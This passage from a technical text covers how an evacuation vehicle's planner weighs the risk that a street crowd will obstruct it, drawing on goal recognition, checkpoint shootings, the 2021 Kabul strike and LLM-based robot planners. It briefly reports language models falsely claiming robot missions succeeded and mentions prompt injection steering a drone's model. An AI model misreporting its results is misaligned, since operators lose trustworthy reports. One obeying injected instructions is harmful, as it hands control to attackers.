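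The planner's own decisions also distort the record. After an alarm the vehicle takes River Road, so nobody finds out whether the group on Market Street would have stood aside. Unless someone keeps watching the junction after the vehicle has left, nobody can learn from the logs that four alarms in five are false. Police records are biased in a related way, because districts with more patrols produce more reports. A planner that takes its prior from these records may send vehicles around the same neighbourhoods every time, which would make the wounded there wait longer.

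Goal recognition, the branch of planning that infers what someone is trying to do from their actions, offers another source of priors. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) estimates an agent's preferences over repeated encounters and uses them as the prior for the next one. This suits a warehouse where the same people come in every day, but a vehicle has no such history for a crowd of strangers. Residents may be a better source, since someone who knows that the water truck comes on Tuesdays can explain why a crowd has gathered.

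The closest civilian comparison is with driverless taxis. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised them in protest by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024, two men there stood in front of a Waymo taxi to ask the woman inside for her phone number. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company suspended its service downtown. These incidents show that the motives for obstruction range from politics to harassment, and that a vehicle which always stops for people is easy to trap. They cannot be used to estimate how often obstruction happens, because reporters do not count the thousands of junctions where nothing happened. It is also unclear how well they apply to a vehicle carrying wounded people, which bystanders might be keener to help or, in a war, more afraid to have near them. The attacks on evacuation robots in Ukraine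 do not show how bystanders would behave either, since they came from an opposing army's drones.

### Inferring a goal from actions

Goal recognition can calculate figures like the drone's 90% and 20% from a model of what people might be trying to do. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), describe their approach as planning in reverse, because the observer starts from some of the actions and looks for the goal, instead of starting from a goal and looking for actions as a planner does.

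Suppose the drone sees a man at the junction carry a barrier into the road. The method then works as follows.

1. The modeller writes a planning model for the man, with the actions open to him and their costs, and lists his possible goals with a prior for each.
2. For each goal, a planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the observed order.
3. The planner then finds the cheapest plan for the same goal that does not include them.
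4. The program subtracts the second cost from the first. The difference, Δ, is small or negative if the actions help towards the goal and large if they are a waste of effort.
5. It turns each difference into a probability of seeing those actions given the goal, 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)), where e is about 2.718. The constant β expresses how strongly people favour cheap plans.
6. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with the priors.

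An ordinary planner can carry out steps 2 and 3. Ramírez and Geffner add to the model a fact that becomes true only once the observed actions have happened in order. They then run the planner twice, once to reach the goal with that fact true and once to reach it with that fact false.

All the numbers in the table below are invented, costs are in minutes, and β is 1. Without the barrier, the man would have to push a parked car across the road to block it. He could keep the truck's space free by standing there and waving cars on.

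| Man's goal | Prior | Cost with barrier | Cost without | Δ | Chance of the action, given the goal | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the vehicle | 5% | 2 | 5 | −3 | 95% | 20.8% |
| Keep a space for the water truck | 20% | 3 | 4 | −1 | 73% | 63.7% |
| Walk home | 75% | 4 | 1 | +3 | 5% | 15.5% |

The posterior probability of obstruction is close to the 19% from the drone's fixed rates, but the program can now also identify the most likely innocent explanation. An operator can check that explanation, for example by asking the water company whether a truck is due.

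The result depends on the list of goals as much as on the arithmetic. If the modeller does not know about the water truck and gives its 20% to walking home, the estimated chance that the man means to block the vehicle rises from 21% to 51%, even though his behaviour is the same. The method divides probability only among the listed goals, so behaviour that serves an unlisted innocent purpose can count as evidence of a guilty one.

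β is a judgement as well. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes it as a setting that users tune to how efficient they take the observed agent to be. If people in this street care little about saving a few minutes, a β of 0.2 may be more suitable, and the 21% falls to 8%.

An earlier version of the method, from 2009, kept only the goals for which the observed actions belonged to an optimal plan. Ramírez and Geffner show its weakness with an example in which someone takes a slightly roundabout path across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six goals. The 2009 version would rule out all six. The new version at first ranks three of the wrong goals highest, but the ranking changes as the walker turns, and by the eleventh step it has identified the right goal.

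Their tests were encouraging on accuracy but less so on speed. In a puzzle with 20 possible goals and a tenth of the actions visible, a planner that finds optimal plans always ranked the true goal among the top candidates, but about six goals tied for first and each problem took about 20 minutes. A quick planner took less than a minute but never ranked the true goal among its top candidates. A problem with only two goals took about a second, so the three goals at the junction would be manageable within the drone's two minutes, even on 2010 hardware.

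A more serious limitation is that software generated all the observed behaviour by planning towards a hidden goal. The tests therefore show that the method can recognise the goals of planning software, but they provide no evidence about how well it would work on frightened people in a street.

A neural network trained on video could in principle replace this kind of modelling. Geffner argues in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) that we should not rely on learning alone, because learners cannot provide an account of goal recognition that works in any domain. For the junction, a network would also need many recordings of people obstructing rescue vehicles in this city, and these may not exist.

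### People who do not take the cheapest way

Ramírez and Geffner's method assumes that people are more likely to follow efficient plans than inefficient ones, that they know their situation, and that their actions have predictable effects. These assumptions are reasonable for a courier, but all of them regularly fail in a city under threat.

Frightened people do not reliably choose the safest action. The shopkeeper with the barrier would be safer indoors, so a planner that assumes he avoids risk cannot easily explain why he is in the road. Someone fleeing may run for the nearest doorway, and if it is across the street, the first few seconds look the same as an attempt to intercept the vehicle. Curiosity is hard to model for a different reason, because a child who walks up to a strange machine to see what it does has no destination for a planner to plan towards.

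Deception is the hardest case, because someone who knows how the planner infers intentions can choose actions that fit an innocent goal, such as waiting beside the water containers until the vehicle is too close to turn round. The comparison of costs then lowers the planner's estimate of the threat when it should raise it. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies the same comparison to a robot's own plan, so that people watching can tell where it is going. A UGV that moves to its side of the road early would give the people at the junction less reason to fear it.

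Soldiers at military checkpoints have to judge an approaching driver's intention from his response to signals, often with fatal results. One US Army lawyer told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that if a car keeps speeding after a warning shot, soldiers infer that the driver has seen the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose. This is a form of goal recognition that assumes the driver is informed and rational. But the clinic's interviewees described drivers who had bad brakes, had left their glasses at home, were on the phone, could not hear the shot over the radio or were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. One officer said that nine times out of ten, people who came too close "just weren't paying attention".

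Figures from Afghanistan and Iraq fit this account. Oppel (2010) reported that American and NATO troops firing from convoys and checkpoints in Afghanistan had killed 30 people and wounded 80 since the previous summer, and that none of the victims had proved to be a danger. According to Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal*, the American commander there told his troops that he knew of no such shooting in more than nine months in which the vehicle had contained a bomb or weapons, and that many had contained families. For Iraq, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011) counted 13,963 convoy and checkpoint incidents in leaked US military logs from 2004 to 2009. Most ended harmlessly, but 681 civilians died, more than 80% of all those killed. One was an elderly driver who had cataracts and whose brakes did not work. Channel 4 News, which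 drew on the same leak, said it could not independently verify the documents (*Iraq war files*, 2010).

These figures describe people whom troops shot, or incidents that troops recorded, and leave out the cars that stopped as asked, so none of them is the prior probability that a soldier at a checkpoint would want. They do show that a driver's failure to respond is very weak evidence of an intention to attack.

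The Joint Civilian Casualty Study's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), written for the US command in Afghanistan, found the same problem at an earlier stage. In about 90% of recent incidents in which warnings escalated and civilians were harmed, troops were still trying to determine whether there was hostile intent. Many of the misunderstandings arose from local habits and conditions. Farmers who dug in their fields at night, when it was cooler, looked as if they were burying bombs. An interpreter in Iraq explained that people drove fast because kidnappings and car bombs made it dangerous to linger. Canadian forces introduced green lasers to signal cars to stop, which confused the Afghans they asked because green means go.

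Local habits like these affect the drone's two rates, which are used in Bayes' rule. Suppose a company trained the detector in a city where few people move barriers, but traders on Market Street move theirs all morning. Peaceful groups now trigger the detector 40% of the time instead of 20%. An alarm then means an 11% chance of obstruction, but a planner using the old rate still calculates 19%. The vehicle makes needless detours, and traders come under suspicion for setting up their stalls.

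An error in the other rate is worse for the patients. If obstructive groups here stand across the road and only half of them carry anything the detector recognises, the chance of obstruction is 3.2% when it detects no sign. The planner reports 0.65% and sends the vehicle down Market Street, although the real risk is above the limit. To find either error, someone has to watch Market Street on ordinary mornings and count, because checking the arithmetic would not reveal it.

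### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Watching people for longer does not necessarily reveal their intentions. On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans, US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours. They then destroyed it with a missile, believing it was about to be used to attack the airport. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

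CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), the transcript of the briefing at which the general admitted the mistake, sets out the observations. More than 60 reports of imminent threats had come in over 36 hours, and they repeatedly mentioned that the attackers would use a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. At 8:52 that morning, a white Corolla arrived at a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Up to six drones were watching the compound. During the day, the men in the car picked up a bag, unloaded bags and jugs, dropped off passengers and loaded items that the watchers took for explosives. One place they visited housed an office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation.

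For each of these events, Bayes' rule requires two numbers: how likely it is if the men are preparing an attack, and how likely it is if they are at work. Men who run errands for an aid office also carry bags and load containers, so the two numbers are close and the event should barely change the belief. The error builds up if the watchers consider only the first number. Suppose they begin with a belief of 1% and treat each of eight ambiguous events as one and a half times as likely under an attack, when in fact it is equally likely either way. By the evening they have reached 21% without having learned anything. (These figures are invented, and nobody has published what the team believed at each stage.)

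The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) examined a strike on a car in Kabul that killed 10 civilians. It found that the strike team had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat, mainly because of how it interpreted intelligence and the car's movements. The review found no violation of law. It attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already thinks) and communication breakdowns. It recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during missions and a review of how teams check for civilians. Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report that the review also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch, although the strike team had reported only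 two adult men.

The full investigation is classified (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021), so outsiders cannot check how the inspector weighed the evidence. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) responded by calling for long-overdue changes to US policy on lethal force. McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, but later said that the team had lacked the time to learn the car's normal pattern of life.

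US forces also closed the airport gates in response to the threat reports. That slowed the evacuation, but they could reopen a gate if the reports proved wrong. Nearly all of an evacuation planner's options are reversible in this way. The planner can still repeat the Kabul error if it sends the drone back for a second look and counts the same barrier as new evidence, which would raise the 19% to 52%. A sensible precaution is to record, next to each observation, how often peaceful people do the same thing, and to get that figure from someone who has not seen the planner's current estimate.

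### Beliefs that change during the trip

So far the group at the junction has been either obstructive or peaceful from start to finish. The general framework for acting under this kind of uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has the following parts:

- **States:** the ways the world might be, some of which the planner cannot see directly. Here the vehicle's position is visible and the group's intention is hidden.
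- **Actions:** wait for the drone, take Market Street or take River Road.
- **Transitions:** the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters once these two are known.
- **Observations:** a warning sign or no sign, with a probability for each in every state.
- **Costs:** here, minutes of travel and late arrival.

The planner never knows the state, so it keeps a belief over all of them and updates it after each action a and observation o:

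new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

The sum runs over every state s the world might have been in and adjusts the old belief for possible changes. The first factor weights the result by how likely the observation is in each new state s′. The sign ∝ means that the planner then scales the numbers to add up to 1. If intentions never change, this is the same calculation as in the table of 1,000 junctions.

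If intentions do change, evidence becomes less reliable over time. Suppose the drone sees no sign, which leaves a 0.65% chance of obstruction. If one peaceful group in 100 turns obstructive before the UGV reaches the junction, the chance rises to about 1.6%. If two in 100 do, it rises to about 2.6%, which is over the limit even though the drone made no mistake.

A POMDP also lets an observer plan what to observe. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) points out that older methods, which match observations against a library of known plans, do not easily let an observer work out which observations it needs. It therefore combines goal recognition and planning in a single POMDP, so that the observer can decide whether getting a better view of someone is worth the effort. In the evacuation, the decision to wait two minutes for the drone is of this kind.

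Because transitions depend on the vehicle's action, the model can also include its effect on people. A UGV that waits for two minutes at the end of Market Street with a drone overhead may draw a crowd or frighten the shopkeeper into fetching his barrier. The modeller can represent this as a higher probability that a peaceful group turns obstructive while the vehicle waits. That probability has to come from observing how people behave around such machines.

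## Computing a plan that survives surprises

Given a 5% or 19% chance that the group at the junction will obstruct the UGV, the planner still has to choose actions, such as which road to take. It can do this in several ways, which differ mainly in who decides how to respond to a surprise, and when.

### Fixed plans, branches and replanning

A fixed plan is a list of actions that the vehicle carries out regardless of what it observes, such as "Drive along River Road to the medical post." The medic can read it at a glance, and the vehicle can follow it without a radio link. It fails if a lorry blocks the road, so in a city it suits short trips on roads that someone has just checked.

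A plan with branches sets out in advance how the vehicle will respond to the lorry. Its most general form is a policy, which assigns an action to every situation the planner foresees. Planning researchers call a policy safe if the vehicle can still reach its goal from every situation the policy might lead to. A commander can approve the branches before departure, and the vehicle can follow them even after losing radio contact. But the number of branches grows quickly. Ten junctions that may each be open or blocked give 1,024 combinations, and these still don't cover events nobody foresaw, such as a burst water main.

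With replanning, the planner makes a plan for the situation as it looks now and a new one when the situation changes. *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) gives algorithms for replanning before every action, only when necessary, or while the vehicle is still acting. Replanning before every action reacts soonest but takes the most computing time, while replanning only when necessary requires a way to detect that the old plan has failed. All three can cope with the water main, but none can undo an action. If the planner has sent a wide vehicle down an alley, every new plan must start by reversing out of it. Replanning also produces a route that the commander has not approved.

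The French Army's CoHoMa challenge, a competition in collaboration between people and robots, shows one way to keep that approval. In its second edition, a crew in an armoured vehicle had to cross dangerous ground, with metre-wide red cubes standing for explosive traps. ISL (2023), a research institute whose team came second, also mentions fixed and mobile enemies and terrain that disturbed radio signals, although nobody jammed them. Godet, Lesire and Bit-Monnot (2023), in *Multi-Robot Task Planning to Secure Human Group Progress*, describe a planner for a team with six UGVs, three UAVs and only four operators. (They date the event to 2022 and ISL to May 2023. The organiser, Battle Lab Terre, had planned the first edition for spring 2022, so 2023 is more likely.)

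This planner replans only when an operator asks. The robots' detectors tended to report several false obstacles beside each real one, so an operator has to confirm an obstacle before it enters the planning model. The operator then requests a plan, can reassign an action to a different robot, and approves the result. To keep plans readable, the program merges a chain of movements into one line, such as "Move UAV to L12". The planner ignores uncertainty, so the operator has to judge it unaided.

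That omission matters in Godet and colleagues' simulated test mission. The first plan took the shortest route, with robots ahead of the people. The robots found an obstacle that would have taken 15 minutes to secure, so the second plan was to go back and explore another route. That route had an obstacle too, and this time securing it was the faster option. Each plan was the quickest for the map at that moment. But the planner treated every unexplored road as clear, just as the model in the evacuation example treats River Road, so it did not account for the possibility that the detour would also be blocked.

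Replanning is also useless if it takes too long. The first version of this planner took 333.59 seconds to produce its first plan, in missions where some tasks take less than a minute. Godet and colleagues then rewrote the planning model, and the planner produced the same plans but found the first in 13.61 seconds. They had originally defined the task "go to a place" as moving one step and then going to the place, with separate copies of that definition for people, UAVs and UGVs. For a journey of *n* steps, the planner had to search a tree with 2 + 3 × 4ⁿ nodes. One of their changes was to use a single shared copy, which reduced the tree to 2 + 10*n* nodes. For a five-step journey, that is 52 nodes instead of 3,074.

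### Breaking a task into smaller ones

The CoHoMa planner is hierarchical, which means it breaks a large task into smaller ones until it reaches actions that a robot can carry out. Full Spectrum Command broke down a captain's orders in the same way, but its developers fixed the breakdown by hand. A hierarchical planner instead chooses from a library of alternative methods for each task.

Patra, Mason and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models*, applied this to a simulated search and rescue. Suppose a UAV finds a person who needs help. A rescue could go as follows:

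1. The UAV cannot help the person itself, so its method for "rescue" passes the task to a free UGV.
2. The UGV has no medicine. It can fetch some from the base or meet the nearest robot that carries some.
3. It then drives to the person in a straight line, along a right-angled path or in a curve. Debris may block any of these.
4. On arrival it tries the method for treating an injury, but an inspection shows that the person is trapped and unhurt. The method fails.
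5. The program tries the other method for "help a person", which is to clear the debris.

In step 5 the program looks for methods that suit the current state of the world. It cannot return to an earlier state and choose differently, because the fuel and medicine already used are gone. It also excludes methods that have already failed at the same task, although Patra and colleagues point out that one of these might work later. In a city, for example, a blocked street can reopen when a lorry drives away.

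A vehicle can make mistakes from which it cannot recover. In the published code, a UGV reaches such a "dead end" if it clears the debris around someone who is also injured. To avoid dead ends, the program can simulate each available method several times with random outcomes before choosing one. The researchers tested this on rescue and four other simulated domains, with 50 random problems per domain and 50 runs of each problem. Five simulations per choice were enough to cut retries sharply, and the success rate kept rising as simulations increased to 250, with the largest gains in domains with dead ends.

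The definition of the "best" method is a value judgement. Patra and colleagues compared two scores, the rate of success and efficiency, which is one divided by the total cost. Suppose one method costs 10 and always works, while another costs 2 and works half the time. If a failure scores zero, their average efficiencies are 0.1 and 0.25, so a program that maximises efficiency chooses the unreliable method. This may be sensible for delivering blankets, but a commander should know which score the program maximises before it is used to transport patients.

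The results come entirely from simulation, and the planner's estimates of what might go wrong are only as accurate as its simulator. The method also does not represent time, so it could not express the 15-minute deadline in the evacuation example without an extension. Still, it suggests a sensible division of work for a city, in which the commander approves branches for dangers that people can foresee, especially those that lead to dead ends, and the vehicle replans small matters such as how to get round a skip.

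### The two roads compared

The evacuation example is small enough to work out by hand. The planner can use the fixed plan for River Road, send the UGV straight down Market Street, or have the drone look first and send the UGV down River Road only if the drone sees a warning sign.

Under the look-first plan, the drone sees a sign at 235 of the same 1,000 junctions, and the trip takes 13 minutes including the wait. At 760 junctions it sees no sign, the group is peaceful and the trip takes 8 minutes. At the remaining 5 it sees no sign but the group obstructs, and the trip takes 27 minutes. The average trip time is (235 × 13 + 760 × 8 + 5 × 27) / 1,000 = 9.27 minutes.

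| Plan | Average time | Longest time | Risk of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Street directly | 6.95 minutes | 25 minutes | 5% |
| Look first, then River Road if there is a sign | 9.27 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.5% |
| River Road | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 0% |

Three common ways of choosing a plan each select a different one here. Expected-value planning minimises the average time, so it selects Market Street. Worst-case planning minimises the worst-case time, so it selects River Road. Chance-constrained planning minimises the average time among plans that keep the risk within a limit. With a limit of 2%, it selects the look-first plan, even though that plan has the longest worst-case time. Each plan is best by a different criterion, so calling one the best justifies it only if the criterion is stated.

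The commander also has to say when the limit applies. The risk is 0.5% at departure but rises to 0.65% once the drone has seen no sign, because the calculation no longer includes the trips that would have gone by River Road. Both figures are well below the 2% limit. But if the group's prior chance of obstructing were between 14% and 20%, the plan would be within the limit when the UGV left and over it when the UGV turned into Market Street.

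### Choosing a route by lot

The look-first plan uses only a quarter of the permitted risk. A planner can use the rest by choosing randomly between plans. If it sends the UGV straight down Market Street on one trip in three and looks first on the other two, the average time falls to about 8.5 minutes and the risk is exactly 2%. In theory, this is better than any of the three plans that meets the limit. Random choices like this are often optimal when a planner must limit average risk.

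Randomized plans are harder to justify to the people in the vehicle. Before the draw, every patient faces the same 2% risk and gains about 46 seconds on average compared with always looking first. After the draw, a third of them face a 5% risk, which the commander has already judged too high. The plan stays within the limit only because the calculation averages their 5% with the 0.5% that the other patients face. A patient who arrives late could fairly ask why the drone did not look first, and it would be a poor answer to say that a random number decided it.

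Lotteries can be fair when people compete for something they cannot share, such as the last seat in a vehicle. The patients here are not competing in that way, because sending one directly does not make another's trip safer. If minutes matter more than certainty for some patients, the medic can identify them and the commander can approve the direct route for them. If they account for a third of the trips, the averages are the same as for the lottery, but each patient's route is chosen for a reason specific to that patient. Otherwise, the limit should apply after the draw, which rules out the mix.

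### When the group learns the rule

All these calculations assume that the group's intention does not depend on the plan. That assumption can fail, because people can watch the drone for a few days and work out that a barrier in the road sends the UGV to River Road.

If groups that intend to obstruct learned to hide their barriers, the drone would miss all of them but still wrongly flag a fifth of the peaceful groups. The look-first plan's risk of lateness would go back up to 5%, the same as driving straight down Market Street, and its average time would rise to 9.9 minutes, almost three minutes longer than the direct drive. A planner that still used the old detection rates would report the earlier, lower risk.

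A group can also choose the UGV's route by faking the sign. It only has to carry a barrier into Market Street, and the rule then sends the vehicle down River Road every time. The planning model cannot account for this danger because it includes no probability that someone is waiting on River Road.

A useful test for telling chance from strategy is whether the other side would behave differently if it knew the plan. If it would, past frequencies are unreliable, and the planner has to consider the most harmful response to each possible plan. This is worst-case planning again, except that an opponent causes the worst case instead of bad luck. Computer scientists use the term minimax for the search for the plan whose worst case is least bad.

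Suppose an opponent can block one of the two roads on each trip, and a blocked vehicle always arrives late. If the UGV always uses the same road, it will be late every time once the opponent notices. If the operator tosses a coin before each trip, the UGV will be late half the time whichever road the opponent blocks, and no other way of choosing can guarantee better. This lottery is easier to defend than the earlier one because it gives every patient, including those whose vehicle is then blocked, a better chance of the vehicle arriving on time than any rule the opponent could learn.

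But being late on half the trips is 25 times the permitted risk. A better calculation can't solve this. The commander needs another option, such as a third road or people who can keep one of the roads open. Without one, she has to relax the limit openly or hold the vehicle back.

Military trials are only beginning to address opponents who adapt. At a later CoHoMa event west of Paris, General Tony Maffeis, head of the French Army's technical branch, said robots were already useful for tasks such as surveillance and mine clearing. He added that the army still had to prove they could be "more effective when they come into contact with an adversary" (Malay Mail, 2025).

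### A vehicle too cautious to move

A planner should not treat everyone queuing for water as a clever opponent. Suppose the commander's 2% limit applied to the chance that someone steps in front of the UGV. If ten people along Market Street each have an independent 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. With five people on River Road, it is 2.5%. Both roads exceed the limit, so the UGV, which has two wounded people aboard, would have to stand still.

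*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, which arises when a planner steering a robot through a crowd predicts each pedestrian's path separately. The uncertainty about where people will be grows until it covers all the space ahead. Every path then looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

Trautman and Krause argued that predicting people's movements more accurately is not enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. There may be no gap even if the planner can predict exactly where everyone would walk in the robot's absence. People get through crowds because others make room for them, so the two researchers modelled the robot and the pedestrians together, with each adjusting to the others. Trautman and colleagues later tested this approach with real crowds in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), which covers 488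 runs. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative one.

It is reasonable to assume that pedestrians will make room for a vehicle under ordinary conditions. That assumption is less reliable in a frightened city, and an obstructive group will deliberately refuse to move. A UGV can still use the assumption safely if it moves forward slowly enough to stop when nobody steps aside. This gives peaceful people a chance to let it through and gives the UGV some information about those who do not.

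The limits can also prevent freezing. The original 2% limit is on lateness, which the UGV cannot avoid by standing still. Since River Road takes 11 minutes and the deadline is 15, the UGV can wait for at most four minutes, enough time for the drone to look twice. A limit on the danger of moving should always come with a similar limit on the harm of waiting.

### Plans that allies can read and opponents cannot

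An opponent can learn the drone rule by watching the vehicle follow it. Hiding the vehicle's intentions would make this harder, but it would also make the vehicle harder to predict for the medic at the post and the residents who have to get out of the way.

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) treats readable and ambiguous plans as versions of the same problem. An observer has a list of goals that the vehicle might be pursuing and sees only part of what it does. To confuse an opponent, the planner looks for a plan whose visible part fits at least *k* of those goals; to inform an ally, it looks for one that fits at most *j*.

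For example, suppose the UGV could be going to either of two medical posts or to a depot, all near a ring road. If it takes the ring road, an opponent who can see only that road cannot tell which of the three places it is going to, so *k* is 3. The trip may take longer if the ring road is not the shortest route.

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2020), by the same three researchers, presents two methods for planning with both allies and opponents in mind. One finds the best combination of clarity for allies and confusion for opponents, and the other is quicker and aims for preset levels of each. Both depend on the two audiences having different sensors or background knowledge. The operator can create such a difference by telling the medic the destination over an encrypted link that the opponent cannot read.

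The crowd on Market Street does not meet this condition. Residents and would-be obstructors watch the vehicle from the same place and know the same streets, so movements that reveal its destination to one group reveal it to both.

A partial solution is for the planner to make the UGV's immediate movements obvious while varying its routes and departure times. Someone crossing the road needs to know what the vehicle will do in the next few seconds, such as which side it will pass on and whether it will stop, but not which medical post it is heading for or when the next trip leaves. Obvious movements also help an obstructor a little, because they show him which side to block. But most groups are peaceful, and confusing them about the next few metres risks a collision, so clarity should come first. The vehicle's status must also be clear, because the law does not allow false medical markings.

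### Language models as planners

So far a person has had to write the planning model, with its actions, costs and probabilities. Since about 2022, researchers have tried using large language models for this, since they can turn an ordinary sentence into a series of steps. This appeals to rescue services because a medic can type a request but is unlikely to write a planning model.

*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran et al., 2025) tested this with a real UAV and UGV. The user types a mission, and a language model works out which objects are relevant. The UAV flies over the area, looks for those objects and roads, and sends the UGV a small map. The language model then plans the UGV's route in short stages and revises it as the map changes. A separate program rejects steps that are badly formed or impossible on the map.

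In the main comparison, the user asked the robots to triage a chemical spill about 100 metres away, without mentioning barrels. The air-ground team succeeded in five of six runs. The UGV alone failed all three of its runs because it could not find the spill, but it succeeded in all three runs with a complete map made from satellite images. The drone's map evidently helped a great deal, but the samples are tiny. Five successes in six runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 36% and 99%.

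Two longer demonstrations took place in an office park with moving cars and pedestrians. The UGV drove 765 metres in one and 695 in the other, and was under autonomous control 90% and 93% of the time. Users sent it about 20 messages on each trip. A safety operator had to take over for buses, potholes and kerbs that the UGV had not detected. In the second demonstration, the robots searched for people. They correctly identified five, missed one and reported one who was not there.

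In separate tests of the UGV without the drone, two of 11 missions failed. In one, a gust of leaves interfered with the laser sensor and the vehicle lost track of its position. In the other, the vehicle lost its radio link and could no longer reach the language model, which ran on a remote server. Cladera and colleagues used GPT-4o, released in 2024, so a current model would probably plan better, especially when exploring without a map. But it would not detect kerbs that the sensors miss, and the vehicle still could not use a remote model if someone jammed its link.

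*HEROIC* (2026) addresses the dependence on a radio link by using language models small enough to run on the robots. Its UAV and UGV coordinate only in natural language and divide the work according to what each one's camera can resolve. All the tests were in simulation, and most of the main results come from a simplified model of the system. In a search for a lost hiker, where the UAV had no clues to follow, the team did no better than a UGV that systematically swept the area.

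Other recent results for robots in general are encouraging but uneven. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a planner using GPT-5 produced workable controls for 91.4% of missions, but the controls did what the user had asked in only 87.9%, so about one workable result in 26 carried out the wrong mission. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) reports that all 18 runs in its selected series completed their tasks, 13 of them with a language model involved. However, only three of the five original runs in one condition had succeeded, and the series includes two replacements. Requiring answers in a fixed format, a small technical choice, cut one model's score from 87.3% to 19.1% and raised a smaller model's from 70.0% to 77.7%.

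Language models are also unreliable at assessing their own work. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared several models controlling a simulated robot. Every model that failed at least once also reported successes it had not achieved, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success every time. No operator should therefore accept a planner's own report that the patients have arrived. Claude 4 Sonnet completed every trial but took between 30 and 150 seconds per request, and the slowest of these times are longer than the drone's entire look at the junction. Faster models have appeared since.

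*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) avoids this problem by judging success from flight data. It tested 22 setups on simulated drones, and most missions succeeded. One mission checked whether the model would refuse an instruction that someone had slipped into its input. This matters on Market Street because an opponent who can add text to the model's input has another way to steer the vehicle, and the operator may not be able to see it, unlike a barrier in the road.

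Air-ground teams do not have to use a language model for the whole plan. *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) uses a mission planner trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and tests it in field experiments. For the evacuation, a language model could reasonably turn the medic's request into a draft planning model and suggest what the drone should look for. A conventional planner should then compare the roads, because checking the 2% limit requires a calculation. Other software can check the draft model and the plan before the vehicle leaves.

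## Producing the explanation

The commander has approved the look-first plan, and the loaded UGV is waiting while the drone flies to the junction. The medic who strapped in the two patients sees an open street ahead and asks why they are not moving. Planning researchers have developed several procedures for answering questions like hers. Some require only the question, while others also require a description of her beliefs about the situation.

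### Answering "why not go straight there?"

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions about them. Of these, 157 began with "why", and about 90% of the 168 asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. The participants knew the planning model well, which probably affected what they asked. When planning software was introduced for drilling, its users at first asked mostly about the model as a whole, then about particular actions once they trusted it.

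A contrastive explanation compares the plan with the alternative the person had in mind, which people often leave unsaid. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton reportedly said that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything. The medic's question is ambiguous in the same way. If she means "rather than driving straight down Market Street", the answer is about risk. If she means "rather than setting off along River Road at once", the answer is that looking first takes 9.27 minutes on average and River Road takes 11.

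Krarup and colleagues turn such a question into a new planning problem:

1. The user picks a question from a menu and fills in the action, for example "Why does the plan include the drone check, rather than not including it?"
2. A program adds the alternative to the planning model as a constraint. To forbid the drone check, it adds a fact, "check not done", that is true at the start and that the check would make false. It then adds that fact to the goal, so that no plan with a check can succeed.
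3. The original planner solves the altered problem.
4. A separate program tests the new plan against the original model, so that the comparison is with something the vehicle could really do.
5. The user sees both plans side by side, with the differences highlighted, and can ask a further question about either.

In the evacuation, the medic first rules out the drone but keeps the 2% limit. The planner returns River Road, so she learns that skipping the check would make the trip 1.7 minutes longer on average, but she wanted to know about Market Street. She then adds a second constraint, that the UGV must take Market Street. No plan now meets the limit, so the planner returns nothing. Krarup and colleagues leave the explanation of such failures to others. Here, the planner can lift the limit, plan again and report which rule the result breaks. The medic then learns that driving straight down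 Market Street would save 2.3 minutes on average but carry a 5% risk of arriving late, which exceeds the commander's 2% limit.

A planner can also satisfy a constraint without making useful use of the action the user suggested. In one of the group's warehouse examples, a user asks why a robot does not prepare a certain shelf. The new plan adds that step but otherwise changes little, so the job takes 23 minutes instead of 20 and the shelf stays empty. Krarup and colleagues offer a stricter version in which the suggested action must contribute to the goal, and that plan takes 29 minutes. If the medic asks why the drone does not also check River Road, a planner without the stricter rule could send the drone there after the UGV has passed.

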